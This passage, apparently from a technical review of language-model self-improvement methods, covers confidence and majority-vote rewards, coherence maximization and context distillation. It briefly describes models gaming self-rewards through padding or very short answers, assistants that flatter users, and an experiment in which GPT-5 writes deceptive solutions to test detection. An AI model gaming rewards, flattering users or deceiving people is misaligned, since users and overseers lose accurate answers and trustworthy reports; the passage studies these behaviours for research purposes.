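None of this guarantees that the most likely answer is right, so that has to be tested. The researchers drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six question sets and kept the answer with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every model on every question set, and beat greedy decoding in many cases but not all. For GPT-3.5, choosing among more samples sometimes made arithmetic worse, because short answers have higher probability and the selected answers had skipped the intermediate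 steps.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers built some of the gain into the weights. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school arithmetic, relative to the original model's greedy answers. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. At least one of the 50 samples was correct for most questions, though guessing raises this share on multiple-choice questions. Selecting by confidence misses many correct answers that the model produces.

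### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues derive what happens under a majority-vote reward. Let πₖ be the model after k updates, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if y ends in the winning answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next update maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖πₖ)

The penalty keeps the new model π near the current one. To find the maximum, define

π\*(y) = πₖ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

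If p is the total probability of texts that end in the winning answer, the update is

p → p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). All other answers shrink by a common factor. With β = 1, and with the correct answer in the minority, three updates give:

| Updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Minority answer (correct) | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
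| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If the majority had been right, accuracy on this problem would have risen from 60% to 97%. Instead it falls from 30% to 2%.

In an idealised update that rewards the majority answer, texts that end in that answer keep their probabilities relative to each other. If 10% of them reach it through a bad argument, 10% still do after the update. This update therefore changes how often the model gives each answer without improving the reasoning behind any of them.

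The penalty in this derivation is relative to the current model, so it resets at every update. If it were always relative to the original model and the winning answer did not change, the optimum would stay at 0.80. In practice, developers set such penalties too low for this to help. He et al. tried β = 0.005, for which the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, and the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

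### Does the majority answer always reach certainty?

The theorem in the paper's main text assumes that the winning answer never changes and that p rises strictly at every step. These assumptions don't imply the theorem's conclusion that p converges to one. For example, the sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.70.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. It writes each step as a fraction η of the distance from p to the optimum above, and requires η to stay above some fixed positive minimum. Under that assumption p does converge to one. With α = e^(1/β), each step multiplies the error 1 − p by

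1 − η(α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p)

The appendix bounds this factor by its value near p = 1, which is too small for earlier steps. Because p never drops below its starting value p₀, evaluating the factor at p₀ gives a valid bound below one, so the error shrinks at least geometrically. In the example with β = 1 and full steps, the factor starts at 0.49 and falls towards e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The theorem's convergence rate of e^(−1/β) holds only for full steps, and only in the limit.

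Gradient training may not meet the stronger assumption either. If a single logit controls p, plain gradient ascent on the vote changes p at the rate p²(1 − p)², so η shrinks towards zero as p approaches one. The model still approaches certainty, but its error falls only in proportion to one over the number of steps.

Real runs still converged quickly on one answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answer had 98.5% to 99.8%.

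### Rise and collapse

If training on one problem did not affect the others, the theory would predict that the model settles on its initial majority answer to every problem. Its accuracy on the whole dataset would then equal the original model's accuracy under majority voting. Training would remove the need for voting and do no further harm.

He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem, and tested it on three sets of competition questions. For a while, majority-vote training did as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then test accuracy fell while agreement among the samples kept rising. They varied the temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update batch and the KL penalty, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable choices combined, the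 model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Using more votes per problem made the collapse come sooner. It happened within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer completed the full pass through the data without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the most common answer more reliably, but according to the researchers it also pushes the model more strongly towards that answer.

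The convergence theorem covers training on only one problem, so it does not explain how far accuracy fell. In one test, the researchers took a single round of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates with rewards fixed by those votes. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition sets dropped to zero. A model that kept its starting majority answers would not score zero on competitions where it had been getting some questions right, so updates on some problems must have changed its answers to others.

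The rewards also failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability | Answers became very short |
| Average log-probability, negative entropy | Answers filled up with repetition |

The last two follow from the formulas. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer a probability of 0.35, while 100 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.006, even though the model was more confident at every step of the longer answer. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but lets the model increase its reward by padding. If a 50-token answer has an average entropy of 0.8, and the model then repeats a phrase for 150 tokens at an entropy of 0.01, the average drops to 0.21, which improves the reward even though the answer is worse.

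How long a model trained before collapsing depended heavily on its starting point. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version already fine-tuned on example answers improved for a time before collapsing. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from later training on correct answers. The collapse step has been proposed as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training.

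### One problem at a time

To see whether training corrected mistakes or only reinforced existing answers, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured.

The outcome depended mostly on whether the sample with the highest reward was correct. In two of the 25 problems, the greedy answer was wrong at first but the most confident sample was usually right, which is the hidden knowledge that Huang and colleagues describe. These were the two problems that training corrected.

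Training on one problem could still improve the answer to another. The researchers chose six problems on which the most confident sample was usually wrong and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these were the same two problems that the model had corrected when trained on them directly. It still shows that becoming more decisive in general can help when the model is already close to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that training on barely filtered code improves programming is consistent with this.

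Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 training problems did not collapse, while runs with 512 or more did. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three random seeds. Training on only the 40 problems from one competition improved accuracy on that competition and on a different one. The researchers suggest that the model adjusts its answers to a few specific problems without changing much else. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large in the 32-problem runs as in the 512-problem runs.

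"Safe" has a narrow meaning here, as an extreme test shows. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model mostly agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and nearly unanimous, yet the model's scores on two other competitions rose. The model cannot have learned mathematics from those 32 answers. It may have learned to format its answers correctly or to commit to one, both of which are outward behaviour.

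### Agreement across questions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization, a method that uses how well answers to different questions fit together, which a vote on a single question cannot do. Given a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, it searches for the set of true-or-false labels that is most predictable as a whole under the model.

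The score for a labelled set D is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the model reads the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the label yᵢ. People supply the rule for contradictions, which can be very simple. For example, two different answers to one arithmetic problem cannot both be true, and if review A is better than review B, then B is not better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

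Checking every possible labelling is hopeless for thousands of claims, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
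4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it with probability exp(ΔU/T), where ΔU is the change in U and T is a temperature that decreases as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from poor starting labels. Accuracy dropped only moderately in a test where all the initial labels were wrong. Once the search ends, the model trains on the resulting labels.

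The researchers compared this with training on labels from outside, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for arithmetic and 70 billion for the other tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking arithmetic solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
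| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the model had a skill that human labels could not have taught it well. Before training, direct prompting often did no better than chance on the first three tasks. The model's ordinary outputs barely showed these capabilities, but a signal computed from those outputs was enough to bring them out.

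Anthropic researchers then tried a version of the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model judged which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A different reward model did the scoring, so the result is evidence that the two assistants behave similarly by one automated standard, but not that they work alike internally.

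The method fails when the desired concept is not salient, meaning that the model would not naturally use it to organise the examples. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. Nothing in the question indicated this preference, so making the labels more coherent could not have revealed it.

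The search can also fail by finding a pattern that is too easy to predict. If all the other claims are labeled "true", then "true" is easy to predict for the next one. Without the contradiction rule, the search almost always gave every pair of replies the same label. It rarely did so for the misconceptions, where removing the rule made the results only moderately worse.

### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

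Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a full set of answers as

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, answers 1 to n − 1)

If the model's probabilities are consistent whatever the order of the questions, χ is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Real language models are only approximately consistent in this way. With a suitable code, −χ is also the number of bits needed to encode the answers, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description under the model.

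Their example asks which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Slightly simplified, the model's joint probabilities are:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For each food separately, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30 and each alternative has 0.35, so voting on either question alone would not select mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both foods is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

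Mutual predictability differs from coherence in that it scores each answer given all the others, including later ones. Mayonnaise on both foods scores a perfect zero because each answer makes the other certain. It would still score zero if only one person in a thousand ate mayonnaise, as long as those people used it on everything, whereas coherence would subtract ten bits for the first answer. A set of rare beliefs that all imply each other can therefore do very well on mutual predictability, while coherence also accounts for how unlikely the model found the set to begin with. Neither score rules out giving thousands of claims the same label, which loses a few bits at the start and almost none afterwards.

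The link to accuracy comes from statistical learning theory. Suppose somebody knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a set of answers differs in accuracy between those N questions and the full set by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11 percentage points for a set of answers that takes ten bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. Coherence acts as regularisation here, penalising complicated solutions that might fit the known answers by luck. With no known answers, the bound gives no information, and a coherent set of answers could be entirely false.

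Maximising coherence still depends on known answers, which Qiu and colleagues propose enter through pretraining. They prove that a particular lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution that generates the true answers. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation. They acknowledge that this does not make coherence the best regulariser in practice, and they did not compare it with others. They also conjecture, based on a heuristic argument, that maximising coherence alone amounts to balancing coherence against accuracy on the pretraining data.

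The theorem's assumptions also don't always hold in practice. Pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of what people write, which nearly satisfies those assumptions where people mostly write the truth, but not where a misconception is popular.

In one experiment, researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answer each of 100 arithmetic questions, with a selection of its current answers to the other questions in its context. The model's weights did not change. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, and its accuracy on separate questions rose from about 30% to 40%. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. Early versions of the method sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original context. The text could also become unnatural after many rounds.

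### When coherence tracks truth

Correct answers tend to be coherent because one rule produces many of them. A model that understands addition can use some correct sums to predict which others are correct, whereas random errors have no pattern and take extra bits to encode. But a systematic mistake is just as compressible. If the model never carries the one, its wrong answers also predict one another.

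Wen and colleagues compared a model's own labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to exactly the same accuracy. The model's own labels worked much better as examples for the model. The researchers suspect that these labels match the model's understanding of the task more closely, which would mean that their errors also follow a pattern. Such errors do little damage to the method, but checking the labels for coherence cannot detect them.

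Deliberate deception may be easier to catch. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones to hard mathematics problems. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But when the judge read solutions to about five related problems together, the honest solutions gained more probability than the deceptive ones, which fitted together less well. The deception came from a simple prompt, though, and a model trained to deceive might write wrong solutions that are consistent with each other.

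The kind of model that supplies the probabilities also matters. The researchers used Qwen3 models to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers, then compared the results with human users' rankings of the chatbots. The match improved with the size of the Qwen3 model, most for plain pretrained models and least for chat models. Human rankings are only a rough stand-in for truth, but this is a reason to worry about using coherence on an assistant that has already learned to please people, since its probabilities may favor flattery.

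For the flattering assistant, much would depend on what the developer asks the pretrained model. Its training text contains plenty of both praise and criticism of weak stories, so its labels for "which review is better" could coherently favour either kindness or candour. The model has probably learned the concept behind "which review identifies more of the story's real flaws", so training on those labels could well make the assistant more candid. The developer would then have chosen the direction of the change by wording the question, leaving the model's probabilities to determine the details.

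## Context distillation

Rewards for confidence and agreement mostly move a model towards answers it already favours, which is little help if an assistant that reviews stories favours flattery. With context distillation, a developer can set the direction of the change through an instruction. The developer could put "be candid" before every story shown to a copy of the assistant, called the self-teacher, and train the assistant to review the stories as the self-teacher does, but without the instruction.

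### The original loss

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method to save space. They had a long prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they wanted its effect without including it every time. If C is the prompt, p₀ the original model and X a text from a large corpus, the loss is

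L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Only the weights θ change. The teacher's distribution comes first, so this is forward KL.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would have a different effect from context distillation. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its context, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list trains the model to predict similar texts, but not to start with 64. Context distillation trains it to start with 64 even without the list in its context.

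At larger model sizes, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Human raters still slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it in about 53% of comparisons.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalised the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. In their version, the student can see a shorter prompt instead of none, and the developer can delete the teacher's working so that the student learns to give the final answer directly. They tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks, measuring its overlap with reference answers. The model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them. After distillation it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three-quarters of the gain from instructions.

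Another of their experiments shows how much the student's learning depends on the training texts. The teacher saw a task's instruction, but the student saw only a number standing for the task. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student mostly learned to infer the task from the text. It did the text's usual task with 68% accuracy when given that task's number and 61% when given a wrong number. Mixing the kinds of text across numbers during training lowered its accuracy on the text's usual task to 16% when the number was wrong.

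### The on-policy form

In the version that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use, the student writes the text. It answers question x without the context c. The teacher then reads the context, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. It does not write anything. For an answer y of n tokens, the loss is

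L(θ) = E[(1/n) Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

The expectation is over questions and the student's sampled answers. The student's distribution now comes first, so this is reverse KL. On-policy training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. If the student trained only on the teacher's answers, it would never practise continuing from a bad start of its own.

Suppose the assistant has begun a review with "The ending feels". Without the instruction, it gives the next token "rushed" a probability p of 0.02. The self-teacher gives it a probability q of 0.90. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the reverse KL at this position is

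0.02 × log(0.02/0.90) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.10) = 2.16

The push on the logit for "rushed" is

p(1 − p) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))] = 0.0196 × 6.09 = 0.12

The loss compares whole distributions, so the student gets this push even if it doesn't sample "rushed". Forward KL would give a push of q − p, or 0.88. Both pushes vanish when the student's probability reaches 0.90, but reverse KL is slow to raise tokens that the student almost never uses. If the student's probability started at 0.0001, the reverse push would be about 0.001 and the forward push 0.90. Ye and colleagues also compute the loss over only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so other tokens get no direct push.

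### The implicit reward

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down. By the definition of KL divergence,

KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)) = −E[log π(y | x, c) − log π_θ(y | x)]

where the student samples y. Minimising the left side therefore maximises the average of

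r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

The second term changes with the student's weights, but its direct contribution to the average gradient is E[∇ log π_θ(y)], which is zero by the same identity that makes unfiltered samples useless. The remaining update is ordinary reinforcement learning with r as the reward.

The reward also splits into one part per token, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the example, "rushed" gets a reward of log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81 and the alternative gets −2.28. Reinforcement learning on final answers usually gives every token the same score, so the per-token reward is much more detailed.

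Bayes' rule suggests what the reward measures. Suppose that a single joint distribution P over contexts and answers lies behind both of the model's predictions. Then

π(y | x, c) P(c | x) = P(c | x, y) π(y | x)

and dividing gives

r(y) = log [P(c | x, y) / P(c | x)]

The reward measures how strongly the answer suggests that the context was present. If 1% of stories come with a request for candour, a reader who sees the word "rushed" in the answer should raise their estimate that this story came with one from 1% to 45%. The formula has no term for whether the ending is rushed.

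Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* and show a practical problem with it. On a coding question, generic tokens such as "import" and stock opening phrases received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. They correct this by computing the teacher's log-probability for the same tokens after an unrelated question and subtracting a tenth of it from the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some students opened answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removed these phrases.

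The reward makes such phrases more frequent only until the student uses them as often as the self-teacher does. The gap between the two log-probabilities shrinks as the student uses a phrase more, and it reaches zero at that point.

The Bayesian reading assumes that a model's answers with and without the context fit one joint distribution. Real models need not satisfy this assumption, because they compute the two sets of answers in separate passes. In the example, the answers could fit only if the request for candour had a probability of at most 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. A higher probability would push the probability of "rushed" without the request above 0.02. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models of that time on a basic requirement of Bayesian prediction, that a forecast should not change when averaged over the data the predictor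 expects to see next. The models violated this requirement in several experiments. The loss and the log-ratio reward are still equivalent, but the reward only approximately measures evidence for the context.

### A ceiling set by the context

The loss is zero only when the student, without the context, matches the self-teacher, which has it. The student is therefore trained only towards what the model already does when it reads the context. If the assistant misses a story's flaws even when a user asks for candour, distillation will produce an assistant that is blunt but still misses them. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) listed this limit as a drawback of the method.

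The ceiling is higher than that of sharpening, and usually lower than that of distilling a stronger model:

| Method | Where the target comes from | What an exact match would give |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | The model's own ranking of its answers | The answer it already scores highest |
| Context distillation | The same weights with extra text | What it does when it reads the text |
| Distilling a stronger teacher | Different weights | What the other model does |

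One form of sharpening, which squares and rescales the student's probabilities, would cut the probability of "rushed" from 0.02 to 0.0004, whereas context distillation would raise it to 0.90. A stronger teacher can also add skills that no instruction brings out in the student. For example, Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write general lessons from mathematics problems. Putting these lessons in smaller models' prompts could make those models worse, but training them to match Qwen3-8B with the lessons in its prompt improved them.

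A developer can also update the self-teacher during training, so that its original accuracy no longer limits the student's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) did this on programming problems, where the self-teacher saw the results of running the code. The student ended up more accurate than the original self-teacher. However, the updates have to be slow. When the self-teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, compared with 48.8% for a frozen self-teacher and 49.3% and 50.6% for two that changed slowly. Ye and colleagues found an even larger difference on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the student reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a constantly updated one. The test results in the programming experiment came from outside the model, so the experiment does not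 show that a model can keep improving unaided.

### Instructions, experience and facts

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from its own experience. The model attempted 30 problems and wrote general lessons from each attempt without seeing the correct answer. The researchers put a list of these lessons in the teacher's prompt and trained the student for 50 steps on new problems. The lessons were not always right. In one for Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the model described the holes as walls but correctly advised avoiding them.

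They also distilled system prompts, standing instructions that another method had already optimised for answering medical questions and detecting harmful content.

| Model and task | No context | Context in prompt | Distilled from teacher's answers | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
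| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful content | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The Sokoban row uses the list of lessons that did best in validation games, while the mathematics and Frozen Lake rows average over three random lists. Writing lessons was essential. Putting Qwen3-8B's raw past attempts in the prompt lowered its validation accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while lessons raised it to 77.4%.

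In every row, the distilled student beat the same model with the context in its prompt. The ceiling applies only to an exact match, so an imperfect copy can score higher or lower than the original. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from seeing extra questions during training. The mathematics questions came without answers, so any benefit there probably resembles the gains that Zhang and colleagues got from unchecked code. Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy for the mathematics and game experiments, which could account for some of the smaller differences.

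The method can also teach a model new facts, but those facts have to come from the context. Shenfeld and colleagues took Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B had not seen in training, and gave the self-teacher the relevant material for each question. After training, the student answered 89% of questions fully correctly with no article in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs reached 80%, and the original model with the right article in its prompt reached 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the distilled student scored 98%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. This suggests that the student learned more than fixed replies.

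Results also depended on how well the model could already use a context. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion one did four points better and a 14-billion one seven points better. It was hard to turn a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning first. Context distillation seems to work best when the change is fairly close to what the model already does.

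### When the context returns

If the assistant has fully absorbed the instruction to be candid, repeating the instruction should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, checked this in 14 combinations of models and tasks. In eight of them, putting the original context back after training lowered accuracy. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy or win rate without the context and then with it:

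| Model and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 60.0% / 73.2% | 74.8% / 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 51.4% / 61.4% | 58.9% / 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5% / 43.0% | 51.8% / 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 65.6% / 75.8% | 63.8% / 52.6% |

Llama-3.2-3B learned to answer without the medical prompt, but then did worse when the prompt was restored. The loss does not prevent this because it applies only to answers without the context, while the same weights also produce the answers with it.

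The context also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, with the highest rate, 41.2%, on Frozen Lake. This figure probably overstates the damage, because the model played each game once with the context and once without, using random sampling. A second run without the context would also have lost some games that the first run won. The medical results do not have this problem, since the model always chose its most likely token. There the context overturned 15.7% of Llama-3.2-3B's correct answers.

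Adding a second term to the loss reduced the problem:

KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c))

This term treats the student's answer without the context as fixed and trains its answer with the context to match. The rate of overturned answers fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. But in one Frozen Lake setting where the context was still useful, the term cut the win rate with the context from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each result comes from a single training run.

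Candid reviews without the instruction are therefore not enough to show that training worked on the flattering assistant. The developer should also test it with users who explicitly ask for candour, because training may have changed how it responds to them.

### Contexts that differ by question

An instruction can stay the same for every question, but many self-teachers receive context specific to each question, such as a solution or a critique. The student must then imitate the teacher without seeing that context. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, the optimal student matches the average of the teacher's distributions over the contexts that might apply. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

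*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the student learns nothing from a self-teacher that always succeeds. In the ten-bit version, a checker accepts only ten zeros or ten ones. The student picks each bit at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The self-teacher sees the last bit of the student's answer and repeats it ten times. Because that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far, the teacher's targets average to 0.5 for each bit, which is already the student's probability.

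In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher reference solutions that the student could not see. The student began to mention a "reference solution", and did so more often as training went on. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Their explanation is that the average update is harmless, but each individual update also contains a part specific to one hidden solution, and these parts do not fully cancel out over a long run.

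The form of the context also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30. They compared reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers with two self-teachers. One self-teacher had a reference solution in its context, and the other had a critique in which a larger model copied the student's correct steps word for word and replaced the wrong ones.

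| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer among 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-teacher with a reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-teacher with a step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The per-token rewards may explain this. A reference solution is usually worded differently from the student's answer, so in the plotted examples it made nearly every token of that answer less likely, even when the whole answer was correct. With the critique, rewards were positive on correct steps and turned sharply negative at the mistake. The positive rewards depended on the critique copying the correct steps. When it only stated that a step was correct, the rewards on that step became mostly negative again.

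The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 30 test problems and the best checkpoint was chosen separately for each measure. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), using a related method, found much less sensitivity to what the teacher saw. On a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 77.3% when the teacher saw a full solution and 76.8% when the teacher saw only the final answer. But in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), giving the teacher only the final answer lowered the peak of what the student learned.

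Showing the self-teacher too much of the student's work can also lower the student's accuracy. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, student accuracy was 39.9% when the self-teacher saw only the output of failed tests, 42.6% when it saw one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% when it saw both. Accuracy fell to 44.5% when the self-teacher also saw the student's failed attempt. The self-teacher then tended to stick with that attempt, and reproduced its exact test output 30% of the time instead of 10%.

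All of these contexts include outside information, such as a correct answer or a test result. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a pure own-output signal by having the student write the critiques. On problems unlike those in training, accuracy was 56.7% without critiques, 59.3% with the student's own and 60.6% with GPT-5-mini's. The student's critiques thus produced two-thirds of the gain that GPT-5-mini's did, although the student could consult a verified solution while writing them.

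### Fewer kinds of answer

Some self-teachers read a correct answer that the student itself produced. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show why this can narrow the range of answers. Let π₀ be the original model and c a randomly chosen correct answer. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from π₀, the best student under reverse KL is

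π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(E_c[log π₀(y | x, c) − log π₀(y | x)] / (1 + β))

The quantity inside the average is again the implicit reward. Reinforcement learning that gives every correct answer the same reward would preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers, at least at its optimum. Here, a correct answer gains more if it resembles the demonstrations that the self-teacher usually sees.

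Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry, and the student uses algebra 75% of the time, so 75% of its demonstrations use algebra too. The self-teacher uses algebra with probability 0.9 after reading an algebraic demonstration and 0.3 after a geometric one. These average to 0.75, so overall the demonstrations don't favor algebra any more than before. Yet with β = 0, the formula gives algebra a probability of 0.81. This is because reverse KL averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and the 0.1 that geometry gets after an algebraic demonstration lowers its average sharply. The next round of demonstrations will then contain more algebra. Forward KL would average the probabilities and leave the student at 0.75.

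The experiments found the predicted narrowing. On four sets of science questions, the researchers compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning on correct answers:

| Model and method | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
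| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models were right more often on a single try, but extra tries helped them much less. Token entropy did not reveal this weakness, because it was higher for the self-distilled models on these questions even though their answers covered fewer of the problems.

More varied demonstrations did not help. In a graph path-finding task, the researchers gave the self-teacher correct paths from other models, with different levels of variety. The students still settled on a narrow set of routes and did badly on graphs where the easy routes were often blocked.

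Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss. Their students beat both the original model and ordinary fine-tuning even when each model had up to 128 tries, but that test did not include reinforcement learning. They also used expert demonstrations instead of samples from the student, and found that forward KL worked best in practice. Either choice could have preserved some diversity, though the graph experiment suggests that outside demonstrations alone are not enough.

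## Self-critique against written principles

In self-critique, the model answers first and then judges its own answer against a written principle, whereas a self-teacher reads the developer's instruction before it sees an answer. For the assistant that flatters authors, the principle might be "choose the review that describes the story's faults more accurately".

### Constitutional AI

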